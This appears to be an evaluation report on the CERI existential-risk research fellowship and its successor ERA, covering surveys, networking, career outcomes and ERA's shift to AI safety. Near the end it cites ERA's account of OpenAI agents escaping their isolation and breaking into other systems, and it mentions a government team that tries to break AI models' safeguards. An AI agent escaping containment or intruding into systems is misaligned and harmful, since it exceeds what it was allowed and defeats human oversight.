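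A few fellows worked in teams, and none of them thought they would have got more done or had more fun alone. Many who worked alone would have liked a team. Rudolf thought having more teams would be very worthwhile, and trying a few would take little effort. But people who already work well together are also the most likely to form a team, which may partly explain the positive responses.

All but two fellows were happy with their pay. Rudolf also wrote that CERI paid much more than in 2021, which suggests that the first fellows received less than the roughly $5,000 each that the 2021 grant provided.

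Fellows ranked AI as the greatest existential risk at both the start and the end of the summer, but climate change fell in their rankings. They may have heard better arguments or absorbed the opinions around them, or fewer of the people worried about climate change may have answered the last questionnaire.

### In person or remote

By the end of the summer, fellows who had spent all or part of it together felt comfortable asking about ten other fellows for a career favour, such as an introduction or advice on an application. That is nearly half of a group the size of CERI's. Fully remote fellows felt comfortable asking four. Those who had met in person expected to stay in touch with about five fellows, and the remote ones with two.

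These contacts matter because fellows ranked networking as their top gain. ERA reported the same from a survey after the 2022 fellowship, and said fellows also considered "testing fit" one of the most valuable parts. However, the questions about favours and lasting contact covered only other fellows. CERI had hoped that fellows would meet senior researchers, but the joint survey has no count of those contacts.

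The remote fellows were also a different group of people. Nearly all of them were at SERI, whose call for applications restricted international applicants to the remote programme because SERI could not help with visas. Laidlaw Scholars Network's *Enabling Research in X-Risk* mentions remote fellows in very different time zones whom the programme flew to Berkeley for a three-day retreat. It is an undated account by an assistant organiser at SERI and seems to describe the same summer. Fellows who came to the retreat had spent some time in person, so the fully remote group was probably those who could not or did not travel. People who live far away, or who care less about meeting others, would make fewer contacts under any arrangement. The gap between ten and four is so large that meeting in person probably explains some of it, but we cannot tell how much from these figures.

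Rudolf concluded that being partly in person gives most of the benefits of being there all summer. If so, an organiser could save a good deal on accommodation. CHERI, for example, required fellows to be together only for a week at the start and a weekend at the end. The evidence is good enough to justify bringing every remote fellow to at least one gathering. The evidence that one week together is as good as ten is much weaker, because most of the partly in-person fellows were at CHERI, and because fellows who were together throughout enjoyed the summer more.

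The same problem affects CERI's high score for enjoyment. Almost all of CERI's fellows were fully in person, and they made up most of the fully in-person fellows in the survey. The extra point could have come from the setting or from something else about CERI, such as its mentors or the people it chose. Rudolf thought the setting might have been the main cause. The only useful comparison is with the dozen or so fellows who worked in SERI's office, and even if all of them had answered, a difference between the two groups could come from the city, the office or a few unhappy people. The extra point therefore gives a funder no good reason to think CERI was better run.

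### What a better evaluation would measure

Rudolf and the readers proposed several improvements to the survey. The simplest was to ask mentors whether their fellows had improved. Mentors saw the work each week and had less reason than the fellows to believe the summer was well spent, although they had also given time to it. One reader also wanted fellows to estimate what percentage of the programme's value came from each of its parts. If most of it came from networking, an organiser who wanted to expand might do better to hold many retreats than to add ten-week placements. Rudolf would also have separated fellows with research experience from those without.

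None of them proposed comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, though this would do most to show whether CERI changed careers. The field still lacks such comparisons. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an audit of 17 programmes, found none that had published a comparison group of any kind or a follow-up of rejected applicants. The programmes that discussed what would have happened without them relied on participants' own reports.

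CERI could have started a comparison group with little effort. It had two blind marks for every application, so it could have sent the question about a five-year career to the 24 people just below the line and contacted them again each year. But one year's fellows would be too few. If 80% of fellows later worked on existential risk, the figure among the 24 near misses would have to be about 44% or lower to give a good chance of telling the difference from luck by the usual statistical standards. Detecting a gap between 80% and 60% takes about 80 people in each group, or more than three summers of CERI's size. Programmes would have to pool their results, which is a stronger reason for a joint survey than comparing enjoyment scores.

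Applicants who narrowly missed a place would also be slightly weaker on average than the fellows, and some would find places elsewhere. An organiser could remove the first problem by drawing lots for the last few places among applicants the markers rated equally.

Later follow-up is the only way to check the fellows' estimate of 0.8. Even a fellow who went straight from the 2022 program into such a job could not complete five years in it before September 2027, and most fellows still had degrees to finish.

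## What became of the fellows and the programme

### Papers and projects

The best-documented research from either summer is in AI safety. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (Davies, Langosco and Krueger, 2023) proposed one explanation for two surprising ways in which neural networks generalise. Davies and Langosco's 2022 fellowship project was on the same subject. The paper's acknowledgements do not mention CERI, so its link to the fellowship is inferred from the matching authors and subject. Davies was at Harvard and Langosco at Cambridge, so CERI probably brought them together. The work first appeared at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, within months of the fellowship. Researchers still cite it, for example in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026).

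In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples while doing little better than chance on new ones, and only much later learns to handle the new ones too. In double descent, performance on new examples improves, gets worse and then improves again as the network grows or trains for longer. Davies and colleagues suggested that in both cases the network learns several patterns at different speeds. In their model, the probability that one pattern correctly classifies a training example at time *t* is

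p(t) = γ / (1 + e^(−α(t − b)))

where γ is the highest probability the pattern can reach, α is the speed of learning and b is the moment when learning is fastest. The quickest pattern is a rule of thumb that works on new examples. A slightly slower one fits the training examples but generalises poorly, and the slowest generalises well and eventually wins. Changing only γ, for the quickest and slowest patterns, is enough to turn grokking into double descent.

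The model's fit to both curves is weak evidence for it, because with three patterns it has about a dozen numbers to adjust. A better test was its prediction that grokking should also appear as networks get larger, not only as they train for longer. Davies and colleagues trained small networks of different widths on division modulo 97 and found the effect, which nobody had demonstrated before. The experiment covered only one toy problem and is a long way from making any AI system safer, but it is a good result for a project that began as a summer placement.

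Less evidence is available about the results of the other projects. By December 2022, according to CSER, Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney had finished their policy briefing on screening orders for synthetic DNA. They had examined whether existing guidance was technically feasible and compared two screening methods, one that checks orders against a list and one that uses machine learning to predict what a sequence would do. Peter Rautenbach had written a report on machine learning in nuclear command. CSER did not say whether any company or government had used the briefing or the report.

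Sarah Weiler published an overview of approaches to nuclear risk as a series of posts on the EA Forum. Afterwards, staff at CSER and at ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, invited Weiler to join a project on reducing nuclear risk. Weiler told ERA that this would have been very unlikely without the fellowship. This is one fellow's judgement, but it is more informative than general praise because it concerns a particular event.

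The 2021 projects are harder to trace. Aldred wrote that CERI's YouTube channel had symposium talks from both 2021 and 2022, but no public list appears to connect those talks to later papers or jobs.

### Where the fellows work now

ERA profiled six former fellows in 2023, including Weiler and Catherine Brewer, the two from the summer of 2022. Weiler had become a data scientist at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, working on early warning of conflicts outside the EU. Brewer had joined CERI after one year of an undergraduate degree and had since completed a summer fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. ERA warned that the six were not a representative sample and that the profiles were not meant to prove the programme's impact.

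ERA's *Alumni outcomes* has a longer list of 27 former fellows who ERA says are working to reduce risks from advanced AI. ERA gives no cohort for most of them, but at least seven were among CERI's speakers in 2022.

| Fellow | Field in 2022 | Organisation ERA lists |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander Davies | AI, technical | UK AI Security Institute |
| Pranav Gade | AI, technical | Conjecture |
| Catherine Brewer | AI governance | Coefficient Giving |
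| Hamza Chaudhry | Biosecurity | Future of Life Institute |
| Oscar Delaney | Biosecurity | Institute for AI Policy & Strategy |
| Carson Ezell | Space governance | Harvard University |
| Moritz von Knebel | Future generations in politics | Institute for Law & AI |

Davies has the most striking career of the seven. According to *Xander Davies*, a profile by OATML, the Oxford group where Davies is now a doctoral student, Davies was on the founding team of the UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. Davies set up and led the institute's team that tries to break the safeguards of leading AI models. But Davies had also founded Harvard's student AI safety team as an undergraduate, and might well have reached the institute without the fellowship.

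Seven of 24 is a minimum, because ERA selected the names and left out anyone working on other risks. Four of the seven had studied something other than AI at CERI. That fits Aldred's argument that a project in another field can prepare someone for AI governance. It also fits a simpler explanation, that AI jobs multiplied after 2022 and drew in people from other fields.

ERA's list also needs checking. It places Claire Dennis, a 2023 fellow, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, but a profile on the same page lists Dennis at Microsoft. ERA attributes one testimonial to a fellow of "2022 + 2024", but in 2023 Trinity College attributed almost the same words to Ram Eirik Glomseth, a fellow that year. Ezell, whom ERA elsewhere calls a 2024 fellow, seems to have taken part twice, so not all of Ezell's progress can be credited to the first summer.

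The only estimate for all the early fellows is a rough one that ERA's staff made in 2023 from personal contact and quick web searches. They guessed that about 80% of past fellows were still doing work relevant to existential risk and about 60% were doing research on it directly. Most were still studying for degrees. The 80% matches the fellows' own estimate of their chances of a five-year career in the field but does not confirm it, because the staff's figure includes community building and covers at most two years.

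Several fellows also went to work for the programme itself. According to ERA, Delaney managed its biosecurity fellows in 2023 and Gideon Futerman its climate fellows. Pálya was community manager, and von Knebel was associate director and managed the AI governance fellows. These four made up a sixth of the 2022 cohort. Hiring them gave the new organisation staff who knew what the summer was like for a fellow, but it is weaker evidence of their quality than a job offer from outside would be.

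ERA intended to publish an impact evaluation by the end of September 2023, though it did not promise a date. In the alumni profiles, it said only that it was evaluating its impact in-house and might publish the results. In 2025, ERA advertised a job whose duties included developing "impact assessment frameworks". Neither ERA nor its funder appears to have published a finished evaluation.

### How CERI's fellowship became ERA

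By late 2022 CERI was supporting many projects. Students ran some alone, such as an introductory course, while full-time community builders helped run the fellowship. That December the organisers separated the two kinds of work. CERI became a University of Cambridge student group, and the Existential Risk Alliance took over the fellowship. The organisers gave the general reason that this would help them improve the programme. The fellowship had also become a lot for a student society to manage.

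The organisers changed the name from CERI to ERA because people kept confusing CERI with CHERI, SERI, BERI and LERI. They also hoped to reach new applicants, and liked the sound of "ERA". One reader would have kept "Cambridge" for its prestige, which they thought people in effective altruism tended to underrate. The organisers replied that the new name left them free to run a programme elsewhere, and that the summer 2023 programme would still be called the ERA Cambridge Fellowship.

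In practice ERA gave up little of the prestige, since it now calls its main programme the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship and still holds it in Cambridge. It also treats CERI's history as its own by dating its fellowship to 2021. The "200+" researchers it says it has supported therefore presumably include CERI's 34.

ERA's first summer programme had 31 fellows and lasted eight weeks, making it larger and shorter than CERI's last. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, became its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an established nonprofit that lends a project its legal status and handles much of its administration. Research managers replaced the cause area leads and met weekly with each fellow, who also had an outside mentor. By the end of the first week, fellows had to submit an abstract explaining how their project was meant to have an effect. This new deadline made them think early about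 who would use their work, as Aldred had urged in 2022.

Open Philanthropy gave the 2023 programme £661,720 (about $823,000), or roughly $26,500 per fellow. That works out at $3,300 per fellow per week, slightly above even the higher estimate for 2022, although some fellows took part remotely and needed no room. Longterm Wiki's *Existential Risk Alliance — Cambridge AI Fellowship* records a later grant of £611,738. The renewals show that the funder was satisfied enough to continue, but it recommended the first in January 2023, about four months after the 2022 fellows left, when it can have known very little about their careers.

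### What ERA learned about CERI's methods

ERA kept CERI's long application form and its estimate of two hours. In its review of the 2023 hiring round, ERA called that estimate unrealistic and a mistake. Seventeen fellows reported spending an average of 6.8 hours on the form, with answers ranging from one hour to 20. Nine thought the form slightly too long and eight thought it about right. Fellows had probably taken more care than most applicants, so the average for all applicants may be lower. Nobody seems to have timed CERI's 2022 form, but if it took nearly as long, applicants together spent far more than the 1,300 hours implied by CERI's two-hour estimate.

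ERA planned to shorten the form slightly and considered adding a second written stage, much as Rina had proposed to CERI. It still thought most of the questions were good for picking out the best people. In *About the Fellowship*, discussed below, ERA still estimates that the form takes two hours.

ERA also wanted to change how it marked applications. Its staff had read each applicant's answers together, so a good first answer could influence how they judged the second, and different markers applied different standards. They proposed that one person mark everybody's first answer, another everybody's second, and so on. CERI's method of giving each form two blind markers evens out differences between markers but doesn't stop one answer from influencing how the next is judged. ERA noted that marking by question would mean waiting until the deadline had passed. In its latest call for applications,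 ERA says it reviews forms as they arrive and makes offers early, so it has apparently chosen speed over marking by question.

ERA interviewed 80 applicants, and the interviews changed their ranking considerably, which ERA took as a reason to keep interviewing. The change shows that the interviews measured something the forms did not. To find out whether they measured it well, ERA would have to compare interview and form scores with what fellows later achieved.

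ERA also considered favouring applicants without good alternatives, because the fellowship would make more difference to them. It decided not to ask applicants what they would do if rejected, since that would have given them a reason to make their alternatives sound worse. The organisers of the 2022 joint survey had avoided this problem by asking people who already had a place. Those answers are useful for evaluation but come too late for selection.

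ERA hoped to recruit earlier, to allow more time for visas and to help applicants with competing offers. It has not recruited earlier for its summer rounds. C2D3's *ERA*, a notice on a Cambridge University site, gives 12 April as the deadline for a fellowship that began on 6 July 2026, which is almost the same timetable as CERI's in 2022.

Fellows in 2023, like those in 2022, said in their feedback that other fellows were among the most valued parts of the summer. ERA reported average ratings of 8.4 out of 10 for gains in knowledge and 7.1 for gains in research skill. Its staff thought the lower score might reflect a lack of training in methods, which they had tried to provide without much success. They also failed to hold the networking events they had planned, partly because many researchers were away in August. CERI's summer programme had the same drawback, so organisers who want fellows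 to meet senior people may do better to hold these events in July.

### The turn to AI

In 2024 ERA stopped taking projects on biosecurity, nuclear risk and climate change, and offered places only in AI safety and governance. It said it wanted to focus its resources on an increasingly capable technology. Von Knebel, who had left by then, pointed out in the comments that AI had been just as obviously important in 2023, and asked what had changed.

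ERA gave two main reasons. Cambridge had several AI research groups to work with, including a safety lab led by David Krueger, Davies's co-author. And ERA's AI alumni had done especially well, with four of the six fellows it had profiled continuing in AI safety. ERA thought this showed that people early in their careers could get further in AI than in established fields like climate change.

The six profiles cannot support this conclusion, because ERA had warned against treating them as a representative sample. Von Knebel added that ERA had admitted more fellows in AI than in any other field, that the AI fellows were more senior on average, and that AI jobs had become easier to find. The local expertise was not new either. Von Knebel noted that the same argument could justify keeping a broad range of risks, since CSER studies them all and is also in Cambridge.

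A former fellow who had managed the climate track, evidently Futerman, made a related objection, arguing that any advantage Cambridge had over other cities came from people working on different risks meeting there. London might be better for AI governance alone. Many fellows had said they found it useful to be around people from other fields, and a programme restricted to AI would lose that.

Futerman also reported that 75% of the 2022 fellows in one of the other cause areas now had jobs or PhD offers related to AI risk, about the same share as in the AI track. CERI's smaller tracks had so few fellows that the 75% was probably three people out of four. The figure still counts against ERA's argument, because it suggests that fellows did not need an AI project to enter AI safety.

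Futerman also gave the better argument for the change, which was that AI safety had more junior jobs than work on the other risks, so a fellow who did well was more likely to find one. But some of those fellows would have found jobs anyway, or displaced candidates who were almost as good. Fellows in other fields often knew less about existential risk beforehand, so the programme may have changed their plans more. Futerman was not sure, but thought that on balance the job market favoured the switch. That seems a fair judgement if a programme aims to fill jobs, and a less convincing one if it aims to bring in people who would otherwise never have considered the field.

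### ERA in 2026

ERA now runs more than five programmes a year, up from one annual fellowship in 2025, according to ERA's *Careers*. They include a residency in AI security and an eight-week fellowship on the overlap between AI and biology, which ERA announced with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub in *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship*. Biosecurity has therefore returned to ERA's programmes, but only where it overlaps with AI. ERA lists 16 research managers across its programmes, and Shiralkar is still on the team.

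The main fellowship still resembles CERI's. ERA's *About the Fellowship* and *Frequently Asked Questions* give the terms for the next round, which runs from January to March 2027.

| | CERI, 2022 | ERA, 2023 | ERA:AI, winter 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 weeks | 8 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Fellows | 24 | 31 | 30–35 planned |
| Fields | AI and other existential risks | AI and other existential risks | AI safety and governance |
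| Pay | £5,600 | About £4,800 | £10,000 |
| Housing | Free | Free for in-person fellows | Fellows find their own |
| Support | Mentor | Mentor and research manager | Mentor and research manager |
| Selection | Essay form, interview | Essay form, interview | Essay form, two interviews, references |

Fellows still work in a shared Cambridge office, speak with a mentor every week and present their research at a symposium. ERA also tries to match people who want to work in teams, which many who worked alone in 2022 would have liked. The best fellows can now continue their work with a funded extension of six months or more. This deals with an obvious weakness of CERI's programme, in which promising projects lost their funding after ten weeks.

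The larger stipend partly replaces the free room. It is £4,400 more than in 2022, but it has to cover ten weeks' rent and four years of inflation. Fellows from abroad must find a short let in an expensive city, and they no longer share a college. Fellows in both cohorts valued each other's company highly, so an organiser copying the current terms should consider whether an office alone will bring people together as well as a shared college did.

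The programme has probably changed most in who its fellows are. Most of CERI's 2022 fellows were undergraduates, whereas only four or five of the 24 people in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* seem to be taking a first degree. The others include a lawyer, a former adviser to the Spanish prime minister's office and someone with ten years at Google. Jazon Szabo had already completed two technical AI safety fellowships, and at least seven others had trained or worked in the field.

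ERA's view of the risk may help to explain this. In its call for the 2027 round, ERA described how OpenAI's agents had escaped their isolation and broken into other systems that July, and argued that the next two or three years could be critical. An undergraduate who needs several years to become a researcher is of little use on that timescale, while a lawyer or engineer can contribute almost at once. But people with so much experience are more likely to find their own way into AI safety, so it will be harder for ERA than it was for CERI to show that the fellowship changed their careers.
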